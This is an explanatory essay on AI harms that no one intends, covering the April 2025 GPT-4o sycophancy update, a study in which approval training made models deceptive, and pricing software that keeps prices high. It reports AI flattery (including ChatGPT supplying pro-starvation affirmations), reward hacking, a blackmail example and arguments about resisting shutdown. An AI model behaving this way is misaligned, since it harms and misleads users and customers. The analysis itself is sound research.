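# Dangerous AI outcomes that no one intends

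## What the inference says, and what "unintended" means

Artificial intelligence can harm people without anyone intending it. A company may train a chatbot that misleads its users, or trading programs may cause a market to fall when none of their owners wanted it to. Some researchers think much more capable systems could do damage on the scale of a war or a pandemic, or leave people with no real say over their own societies, even if no one plans it. Writers on AI safety distinguish such outcomes from misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, because the two need different remedies, since police work and criminal law require a culprit.

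People disagree about how likely the worst of these outcomes are. One common argument is that there won't be an AI disaster because nobody wants one. Serious scientists hold both the version about people (no human being wants catastrophe, so none will bring one about) and the version about machines (AI systems have no wish to dominate us, so they won't hurt us).

### "You just don't build it"

Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. At a press event in Paris, LeCun called the idea of a grave AI threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Fortune, 2023). Any such system would run in a data centre with an off switch, LeCun said, and "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a 2019 essay by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, gives the same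 advice, "Don't build one," about an imaginary Doomsday Computer that is malevolent and tamperproof.

Taken by itself, the argument is invalid. Picture a town in a narrow valley where most houses heat with wood. On still winter nights a layer of warmer air sits over the valley like a lid, and the smoke stays under it. Every household wants a warm front room. No household wants smog. By morning there is smog. "Nobody wants it" was true and "it won't happen" was false, so the argument needs more premises. Four would do:

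1. Some actor foresees the disaster.
2. The same actor can prevent it.
3. That actor has reason enough to prevent it, after counting what prevention costs.
4. That actor acts in time.

An actor here is any person, firm, state or AI system whose choices contribute to an outcome. All four premises must be true of one actor, or of several working together. In the smog example, the retired chemist foresees the smog but can't stop it, while the council could ban stoves on still nights but is reluctant to do so before the spring election.

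Given the four premises, the fact that nobody wants a disaster does little to rule it out. It gives people some reason to prevent the disaster, but they may have stronger reasons to act in ways that contribute to it. In a valley where stoves cause smog, everyone has a reason to avoid the smog, but on any particular night each household has a better reason to light its stove, since one cold house won't clear the air. A disaster can also be prevented even when someone wants it. If a saboteur plans to burst a dam and a guard foresees the attempt and stops it, the dam still stands.

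Pinker and LeCun both base their case on more than wishes. Pinker argues that engineers develop AI in small steps, test it before use and keep adjusting it for safety, within a culture that has cut deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. LeCun told the Paris audience that machines would not outsmart people for many years and that experts could keep AI safe. In *Yann LeCun*, an interview in Time, he compared the doomsayers' story to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, skipping the tests, putting a thousand people aboard and hoping. These claims are roughly the missing premises. The foresight comes from testing, the power from the off switch, the reason from the safety culture, and the time from the many years before machines outsmart people.

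The repaired argument is a good one for most products, but it is much weaker for a harm that is both new and large. By Pinker's account, governments and engineers improved safety by learning from accident statistics, after people had died. LeCun likewise credits decades of fine-tuning for the safety of airliners. Learning this way requires many accidents, at a scale society can absorb, so it gives no assurance about the first occurrence of a new harm.

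Pinker also argues that stories in which an AI pursues a badly stated goal and wrecks everything else are "self-refuting". He says they only make sense if people smart enough to design an all-powerful AI would be idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and if an AI smart enough to rewire brains would fail to understand what its instructions meant.

The half about humans assumes that people who are good at building things are also good at foreseeing what those things will do. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley demonstrated a new refrigerant, a chlorofluorocarbon, by breathing it in and blowing out a candle with it. This showed that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable, which were the dangers everyone had in mind. Forty-four years later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that such gases could destroy the ozone layer, a danger that capable people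 had not thought to test for in 1930.

The half of the inference about the AI conflates understanding an instruction with acting on it. A system may understand what its designers meant and still do whatever its training rewarded. Even writers who share Pinker's conclusions about takeover accept that AI systems engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way their designers did not want.

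### "The machines don't want power"

LeCun told the journalist Perrigo in the Time interview that the first fallacy in talk of AI catastrophe is the belief that a system wants control because it is intelligent. He had set out the reasoning in 2019 with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in Scientific American. Their article, *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, argues that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and that intelligence went along with social dominance in our violent primate past. AI systems never went through that selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Pinker makes the same point: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." LeCun still holds this view. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss AI systems that may do science better than scientists, and LeCun comments that "we will still be their boss".

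The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has developed the idea at the greatest length, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). Heylighen starts from the fact that a living thing must keep rebuilding itself or die. Selection therefore gave organisms drives to seek food, avoid danger and, in social animals, gain status. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has nothing to rebuild. If the electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to restore the supply. Its goals come from users' prompts, and developers and markets select it for usefulness to those users. Heylighen concludes that nobody need worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate humanity.

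Even if all of that is right, concluding that "AI won't harm us" requires another premise, that only something with a wish to dominate can do serious harm. That premise is false, since stoves, rivers and viruses can do serious harm without any such wish. Heylighen doesn't believe it either. One example in the paper is an AI that tries to help a user who is about to lose a job, digs up incriminating material on the user's boss, and resorts to blackmail. Another is a chatbot so agreeable that it encourages a disturbed person's delusions. Zador and LeCun list failures in life-critical applications among the real risks, along with the "unknown unknowns" of any new technology. These writers deny that AI will take over, but they accept that it could do harm no one intends.

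There is a real disagreement about the large disasters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a capable system might gather resources and resist shutdown as a means to its goal, even with no drive to do either. Heylighen replies that an agent that tried to list every obstacle to its goal, and the best remedy for each, would never finish. Even a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible courses, more than the particles in the universe, and the real world has no such limit. Heylighen argues that an agent must instead rely on a learned sense of what is relevant, and that language models learn theirs from human writing, which brings human values along with it.

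The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't rule out an agent that gathers resources or avoids shutdown moderately well by rules of thumb, because such an agent needs no complete list of obstacles. Chess programs don't examine 10^88 sequences either, yet, as LeCun reminds Manyika, a $30 gadget will beat you. Heylighen's remaining claim is that the values a model absorbs from text will hold when a task conflicts with them. That may be true of some systems and not others, and only evidence about particular systems can settle it. Heylighen also makes an exception for AI agents that copy themselves with variation, since selection could give them interests of their own, such as an interest in electricity.

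None of this depends on whether AI systems "really" want anything. A program that applies a fixed rule is a tool, but an agent that picks its own steps towards a goal makes choices, whoever set the goal, and can count as an actor in the sense above. Whether a given system is a tool or an agent has to be decided case by case.

### Four outcomes of one stove

"Unintended" covers several different things, and the valley can separate them. Call one of the householders Ruth.

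Ruth lights the stove to warm the front room. The warm room is an intended outcome, one that an actor aims at as a goal or as a means to a goal. Burning the logs is also intended, as a means, though Ruth doesn't care about it in itself. Smoke drifts over the neighbour's washing. Ruth knew it would and would happily do without it, so the smoke is a foreseen side effect. Over the winter, damp wood coats the flue with tar, and one night the chimney catches fire. Ruth had no idea that this could happen, so the fire is an unanticipated consequence. Unanticipated consequences can also be good, as when Ruth discovers during a hard frost that the stove has kept the pipes behind it from freezing.

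"Unwanted", by contrast, means that people dislike an outcome, whether or not they expected it. Ruth didn't want the smoke on the washing, the chimney fire or the smog over the town. She expected the smoke and lit the stove anyway. She didn't expect the fire. She expects the smog every winter, as everybody does, but can do nothing about it alone. "Nobody wanted it" is true of all three outcomes, so it doesn't help to distinguish them.

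The sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, warns against assuming that unforeseen results are undesirable. Later social scientists mostly replaced Merton's "unanticipated" with "unintended", as if the words were synonyms. Frank de Zwart's *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences* (2015) traces this change and argues that it did damage, because it leaves no category for outcomes that people foresaw and accepted but did not aim at. Merton also linked the two ideas in a famous 1949 essay, which defines the "latent functions" of social practices as consequences "neither intended nor recognized".

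De Zwart's complaint matters because a minister or a company that expected a harm and accepted it can truthfully call the harm unintended, and listeners will take that to mean nobody could have known. The remedies also differ. More research and better testing may reveal a harm that nobody anticipated, but preventing one that everybody anticipated requires changing somebody's costs or the law.

### Why foresight fails

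Merton gave five reasons why people do not see the consequences of what they do.

Ignorance is the obvious cause of unintended outcomes. Some ignorance is unavoidable because, as the mathematician Henri Poincaré observed in a passage Merton quotes, small differences in starting conditions can lead to very large differences in the result. Merton thought some ignorance was also sensible, since finding things out takes time, and people who spent all their time predicting the effects of their actions would get nothing else done.

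Error is different because the actor has a belief about the outcome and the belief is wrong. Merton's main example is habit. A procedure works, repetition makes it automatic, and the actor stops noticing the circumstances its success depends on. Then those circumstances change. Merton's extreme case is the obsessive, who refuses to look at some part of the problem.

Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest" describes an actor who wants the near result so much that he doesn't consider further ones. In both of Merton's examples, the unforeseen result is a good one. He borrows a fanciful example from the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico, in whose account men carried their mates into caves to have sex out of God's sight and thereby founded the family. A more sober example is Adam Smith's investor, who looks only for the best return and, "led by an invisible hand", raises the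 income of the whole society.

People can also disregard the consequences of an action when they feel their basic values require it. Merton takes his example from Max Weber's study of Protestantism and capitalism. Ascetic believers worked hard and spent little because they believed God required it. This made them rich, and their wealth gradually weakened their asceticism.

The last of the five involves predictions that change what they predict. People hear forecasts and respond to them, whereas astronomers' predictions don't affect the orbit of Halley's comet. Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow ever poorer. Socialist preaching helped workers organise and bargain together, which Merton thought slowed the development Marx had predicted.

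The editor's introduction to Pinker's essay lists the Y2K bug among prophecies of doom, alongside Frankenstein and nanotechnological grey goo. Programmers spent years repairing date code before January 2000. It is hard to say how much of the calm that followed was due to their work and how much to the danger having been exaggerated, so the calm is poor evidence that the warning was foolish. The same will be true of warnings about AI that people act on. But someone who warns of disaster can always claim credit when none comes, so the absence of disaster alone should not persuade anyone in either direction.

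In *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, Mica (2015) examined what later sociologists did with Merton's list. Some accepted it, some extended it or built it into their own schemes, and some replaced it with another author's, often without knowing of one another's revisions. Mica's summary lists complexity separately, whereas Merton had dealt with it under ignorance. The split has some merit, because study removes plain ignorance but helps much less when an outcome depends on what thousands of other actors are doing at the same moment.

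### Patterns that no one arranged

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that nations stumble upon institutions which are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design." In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick used Adam Smith's phrase "invisible hand" to name the kind of explanation that fits such institutions. An invisible-hand explanation takes a pattern that looks as though somebody must have arranged it and shows how people produced it without having that pattern in mind.

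The standard example is the economist Carl Menger's account of money. Under barter, a baker who wants shoes may find no shoemaker who wants bread. So the baker trades the bread for salt, which more people will take, and then offers the salt for shoes. Others see that this works and do the same, which makes salt even easier to trade. Eventually everyone accepts salt because everyone else does, and the town has a currency that no one proposed.

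The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (1978), distinguished two kinds of invisible-hand explanation. The first, which includes Menger's story, shows how separate acts add up to a pattern. The second explains why a pattern lasts, however it began, by showing that groups with it outlive groups without it. For the first kind, Ullmann-Margalit required each step to be something that people in that position would ordinarily do.

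Such a process can have ugly results. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling moved two kinds of coin, standing for two groups of people, around a board. A coin could stay in a mixed neighbourhood if at least about a third of its neighbours were of its own kind. Otherwise, Schelling moved it to a spot that met this condition. Every move left some other coin below the threshold, and after a few rounds the coins formed solid blocks, far more segregated than the rule required. This segregation, like the valley's smog, is an emergent outcome, meaning a result of many actors' interaction that none of them chose or could have produced alone.

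Nozick also described the reverse, a "hidden-hand" explanation, which traces facts that look accidental to somebody's plan. Conspiracy theories work this way, and some of them are true, so the claim that nobody planned an outcome needs evidence in each case.

### Hirschman's warning

These ideas make it very easy to tell a story in which good intentions end in ruin. The economist Albert Hirschman thought people told such stories far too often. His book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) traces what he named the perversity thesis through two centuries of argument, from critics of the French Revolution to opponents of the welfare state. The thesis is always that an attempt to push society in one direction will move it in the other, for example that relief for the poor will increase poverty.

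Hirschman accepted that this happens, but argued that full reversal is the extreme case and that speakers assert it because it is neat and makes reformers look naive. More often, a side effect cancels only part of the benefit. Seat belts may tempt some drivers to take more risks, but it would take far more recklessness to cancel out the lives that belts save. Some side effects are welcome, as when conscript armies taught young men to read. Hirschman then criticized progressives for their own habit of claiming that disaster is certain unless everyone acts immediately.

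Both habits thrive in arguments about AI. "Well-meaning laboratories will destroy us" is a perverse-effect story. So is "regulation will only hand the lead to reckless developers". Either may be true, but the irony is no evidence for it. What would count is an account of the steps, with each actor doing something ordinary, and some sign of how large the unwanted effect was beside the wanted one. Four questions help to get that out of a case:

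1. What did each actor want? If someone wanted the harm, the case is an attack and belongs in a different discussion. If not, the answer still shows what the actors stood to lose by holding back.
2. What did each actor foresee? The best evidence dates from before the harm, since afterwards nearly everyone remembers having known.
3. Who could have stopped it? It matters whether one actor could have done so alone or whether several would have had to move together, and whether those with the power were the ones with the knowledge.
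4. What ended it? Perhaps somebody noticed and acted, or a safeguard from an earlier scare did its job. Sometimes the process simply ran out of room, and then the modest size of the damage was luck.

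## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users, April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the language model that then ran its chatbot ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. With the update, ChatGPT praised people far too much, confirmed their doubts, stoked their anger and urged them to make rash decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it started rolling back the update.

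AI researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, usually through answers that flatter or agree too readily. Most of what outsiders know about the April case comes from two accounts that OpenAI published within days. OpenAI was unusually frank in them, but it had an obvious interest in looking careless rather than cynical.

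### What OpenAI changed

According to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI meant the update to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. It did not plan for the model to flatter users, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery.

OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company starts with a model that has already learned from a great deal of text, trains it on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In that last step, the model writes answers to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. One signal may track whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether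 users like it. The model's eventual behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much weight it gives each one.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, different handling of the model's memory of past chats, and a new reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

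### How a proxy goes wrong

A thumbs-up is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. OpenAI wanted useful answers, but users give a thumbs-up within seconds, and it may take months to find out whether advice was useful.

At first, such a proxy works well. If the model gives the wrong boiling time for an egg, some users press thumbs-down, training corrects the mistake, and approval and usefulness rise together. But the training program can't measure usefulness, so it reinforces whatever came before a high score. Once the plain mistakes are gone, the easiest way to raise the score may be to add a compliment, which does little harm. Later gains do more harm. People tend to dislike hearing that their plan is bad, so an answer that leaves out the objection outscores one that includes it, and each round of training makes the model a little less candid. Approval keeps rising while usefulness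 falls, possibly to below where it was before any training on users' ratings. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. A measure that tracks something well while people only observe it tends to stop doing so once they make the measure their target.

Suppose a user with two months' savings is quitting their job on Friday to sell scented candles. A candid answer points out that two months is very little and suggests selling at weekends first. A flattering answer calls the plan brave and tells the user to trust their instincts. The marks out of ten below are invented.

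| Answer | Usefulness | Approval | Score with 60% weight on usefulness | Score with 40% weight on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 6 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Flattering | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

If *w* is the weight on usefulness, the score is *w* × usefulness + (1 − *w*) × approval. The candid answer leads by 4 marks on usefulness and trails by 3 on approval, so it scores higher when 4*w* is greater than 3(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 3/7 (about 43 percent). Training makes the model more candid if *w* is above that threshold and more flattering if it is below. Near the threshold, a small shift in weight is enough to reverse the effect of training, even though the answers and the user's tastes stay the same.

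Usefulness can lose influence over the score even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose the score was originally 6 parts usefulness and 4 parts approval, and a developer adds a thumbs signal worth another 5 parts approval. Usefulness still has 6 parts, but approval now has 9, so usefulness falls from 60 percent of the score to 40 percent. Adding a signal that is helpful in itself could weaken an older one in this way.

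### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI tested the update before release, but none of its checks tracked sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which are sets of fixed questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

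OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers people prefer, and by how much they use the product. The same sort of measure had misdirected the training, so the test was poorly suited to revealing the mistake. In the candle example, OpenAI would see approval rise from 6 to 9 and count the change as a success.

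The best warning came from the experienced staff who talk to each new model before release, in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some were worried about the model's tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against good test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

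Staff spent the weekend after the release watching usage and feedback. Late on Sunday night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. This change quickly removed much of the problem. The full return to the previous version began on Monday and took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so many people could have used the flattering version in those few days. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that praised going hungry, and ChatGPT supplied them.

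OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let problems of behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

### Training for applause in the laboratory

Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell from its account how much of the damage came from training on approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, isolated the effect of that kind of training better. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or story. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with different biographies, commented on both versions and voted. El and Zou then trained the model to produce more writing like the winner. In a second variant,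 they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

The instructions told the models to stay truthful. Afterwards, El and Zou had GPT-4o check for false claims and other harmful content in messages about 1,024 new items in each field.

The trained models mostly won more votes and behaved worse. On social media, Qwen trained with the comments beat the untrained version in 57.5 percent of contests, where 50 percent would be a tie. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. One post raised the death toll of a bombing in Quetta from 78 to 80. In sales, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou measured five kinds of bad behaviour in two models and reported increases in nine of the ten combinations.

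The abstract makes the results look neater than they are. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. Its election figures for votes and for disinformation come from different models. The 14 percent rise is also from a low base, since misrepresentation went from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of Llama's pitches, or about three more in every thousand.

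Llama's social media posts, however, contained less disinformation after training, by 29 percent in the variant with comments. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of by biographies, populist rhetoric and misrepresentation still increased. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The experiment also compared the trained models with untrained ones. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would have been a useful control, because any fine-tuning can alter how truthful a model is.

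In the one test on people, participants shown pairs of pitches preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent, almost exactly what the simulation had predicted. So the persuasiveness carried over to human readers. It is less clear whether the dishonesty would too, since real customers can know things about a product that a simulated one doesn't, and El and Zou accept that this might hold the models back. Their experiment makes it credible that training for approval can produce deception that nobody asked for, even against instructions, but it gives little idea how much to expect in a real product.

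### What is known about harm to users

OpenAI concedes that the April update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and that sycophancy raises concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. This is an admission that the update was dangerous, but not evidence that it injured any particular person.

The lawsuits mostly concern the behaviour of GPT-4o and ChatGPT over many months, rather than this update alone. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

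Seven more lawsuits followed that November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. GPT-4o was first released in ChatGPT in May 2024, so proof of those warnings would be weak evidence of what OpenAI knew about the April 2025 update.

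In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases in San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The coordination was procedural and did not decide who was to blame. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over two deaths, which also left blame undecided. That ruling depended on whether the state proceedings would resolve all the claims in the federal suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

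State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The October suits also present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and make them dependent. If a court accepted that argument, sycophancy would be something OpenAI intended as a means to those ends, and this part of the case would no longer be an example of an unintended outcome.

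On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described relatives who were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. One of them, Charbel Habib, says ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son, Mathias, to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

Chat logs can show what the model wrote to someone, but what would have happened otherwise is much harder to show. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that large would die whatever a chatbot wrote, so a list of cases can't establish how many deaths the chatbot caused. The length of the list is also no reason to dismiss a particular case.

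### Who wanted it, who saw it coming, who could stop it

On the evidence so far, nobody wanted the April update to make ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI wanted a more pleasant and effective product. The users who pressed thumbs-up wanted good answers, or simply liked the one in front of them, and none of them was asking for a chatbot that would flatter half a billion people. GPT-4o doesn't count as an actor here because it produced the kind of answer that its training had made likely, and was not choosing its own steps towards a goal.

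OpenAI says that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But they had not measured it in this version, and the testers who came closest to identifying the problem could report only a feeling. All of this comes from the company's own recollection after the event. Internal messages from before the release would be better evidence, and some may yet come out through the lawsuits.

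The update was easier to stop than the smog in the valley. The people who had doubts about it worked for the same company as the people who could act on those doubts, and OpenAI could have held it back without asking anyone's permission. After the release, OpenAI could withdraw the update in a day because it controlled the computers the model ran on and still had the old version.

Error fits best among Merton's reasons for failed foresight. Ignorance explains less, since OpenAI knew about sycophancy and could have built a test for it. The mistake was to believe that good evaluations and satisfied trial users meant a good model. This looks like Merton's example of habit, as OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates in a year. Over the same period, by its own account, far more people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where a pleasing answer may not be a helpful one. Immediate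 interest played some part too. In its first account, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback, and a company with a popular product always has a reason to believe good news about what its users like.

The outcome is encouraging for anyone who believes that a disaster nobody wants won't happen. LeCun's advice was not to build something once you realise it is unsafe, and OpenAI did something close to that. Within three days of the full release, it had noticed the problem and begun withdrawing the update, and it later changed its procedures. OpenAI had the power and enough reason to act, and it did so in time to keep the episode short.

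But OpenAI recognized the problem only after the release. Pinker's confidence rests on engineers testing their products before use, and OpenAI's engineers had tested this update in several ways. The correction then depended on conditions that won't always hold: the flattery was blatant enough for users to complain within hours or days, one company controlled every copy, and that company had little to lose by going back. The rollback also reversed only the sudden increase in flattery. It returned everyone to the previous GPT-4o, whose sycophancy OpenAI's staff had already been discussing. That version was in use when Adam Raine died, in the weeks before the update.

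## Pricing programs that keep prices high without an agreement

No single seller controls the prices in a market, and many sellers now let software set their own. Some pricing programs keep prices well above the competitive level without being told to and without exchanging messages. Customers pay more, and there may be no meeting or email to show a court that the sellers had an agreement.

### Competition, monopoly and tacit collusion

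Economists often study these programs in a small imaginary market where two shops sell similar products that each cost 1.00 to make. In every round, both shops set their prices at the same time, and each customer then buys from one shop, the other, or neither.

The competitive price in this market is 1.47. When both shops charge it, neither can earn more by changing its own price alone. This price is above cost because some customers will buy the product they prefer even when it costs slightly more. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both shops would choose, is 1.92. The last row of the table follows from the market's demand formula.

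| Prices | First shop's profit per round | Second shop's profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.29 | 22.29 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.92 | about 41 | about 20 |

At the monopoly price, each shop earns about 50% more than under competition, but either could earn even more for one round by undercutting the other. Suppose that after any cut, both shops charge 1.47 forever, and let δ be the weight a shop gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's. Keeping the high price is worth 33.75/(1 − δ), and cutting it is worth 41 + 22.29δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is better when δ is greater than (41 − 33.75)/(41 − 22.29), or about 0.39. So a shop that gives the next round's profit at least half the weight of this round's will keep its price high.

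In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without agreeing to, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can do this by reading each other's signs.

### Two programs that learned to punish a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two learning programs into this market to test whether software could learn to keep prices high on its own. The programs were designed only to earn as much profit as possible over time. They started with no information about the market and could not communicate.

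Both used a standard method called Q-learning. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices of the previous round. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations with 15 choices in each, so the program kept a table of 3,375 cells. Each cell held an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging a certain price in a certain situation. In the early rounds the program mostly picked prices at random. As time passed, it more and more often picked the price with the highest estimate. After each round it updated the one cell it had just used:

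new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the situation that follows)

Here α is the learning rate, which was 0.15 in the version that Calvano and his co-authors examined most closely. An invented example shows how the formula can discourage a price cut. Suppose the estimate for undercutting is 600 and δ is 0.95. The program undercuts and earns 41, a very good profit for one round. But the rival responds with a low price, and in that new situation the best estimate is only 560. The new estimate for undercutting is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 560), or about 596, so the estimate fell even though the cut made money. After enough repetitions, the estimate for undercutting can fall below the estimate for leaving the price alone, although nothing in the program refers to a rival's intentions.

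Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of programs, each until both had stopped changing their strategies. They measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 percent means full competition, and a gain of 100 percent means that the sellers do as well as a monopolist. The average gain was 85 percent. In the table above, that corresponds to a profit of 22.29 + 0.85 × (33.75 − 22.29), or about 32 per shop in each round. Other learning speeds and amounts of random trial gave average gains between 70 and 90 percent.

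High profits alone would not show that the programs were colluding, so the researchers took pairs whose prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single round, and then let it set its own price again. The other program cut its price in the next round, for instance from 1.78 to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. Both prices then returned to their earlier level, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program forced to cut its price lost more from the cut than it gained. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices even further before raising them again, which is hard to explain if they were merely drifting back to their earlier prices.

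The programs probably return to high prices because permanent price wars would be too easy to start. While the programs are still trying out random prices, one of them will cut its price sooner or later. If a strategy answered every cut with a permanent price war, both programs would get stuck in one, and the researchers never saw such a strategy survive.

The gain fell to 16 percent when the programs were short-sighted, with δ at 0.35, and programs without any memory also priced almost competitively. Both results fit the theory, since retaliation doesn't deter a program that keeps no record of price cuts or gives little weight to future profits. The gain was 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four, which is striking because people in older laboratory experiments rarely managed tacit collusion with three sellers and almost never with four.

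### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore inferred adoption from structural breaks, meaning sudden lasting changes, in several signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its price. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such signs shifted within four weeks, according to a 2023 article by Clark and co-author Ershov. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

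A station that buys software may differ from its neighbours in other ways, such as having a more ambitious manager. The researchers therefore used the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters, which one station's circumstances are unlikely to influence.

Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because a station with no rival should also have benefited if the software merely predicted demand better or saved money. An earlier working paper by Assad and the same co-authors estimated that margins rose 9 percent for stations with competitors and 28 percent where both of two rivals adopted. Those figures still circulate, but the published version revised them.

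This is the best evidence from a real market, but it doesn't show that the stations' programs had learned to punish price cuts, because nobody outside the companies could see the software's rules. Harrington (2024) notes that a product from one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. If competing stations bought the same program, its design could explain the higher margins, without separate programs having learned anything about each other.

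### Language models as price-setters

Q-learning requires long training before a seller can use it, while a language model needs only written instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 set each seller's prices in the same two-seller market and told it to maximise long-run profit. In each round, the model received past prices and its own results from up to 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself in the previous round. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was also a computer program.

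The researchers tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each, with 300 rounds per run. One version repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to experiment and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold." Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions. With the first, profits came close to the monopoly level and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. With the second, profit averaged 28.6 per shop, a gain of 55 percent.

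In 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the first version of the instructions. Average profit was 27.19, so the profit gain was (27.19 − 22.29)/(33.75 − 22.29), or 43 percent. This was well below GPT-4's gain with the same instructions, but still far above the competitive level.

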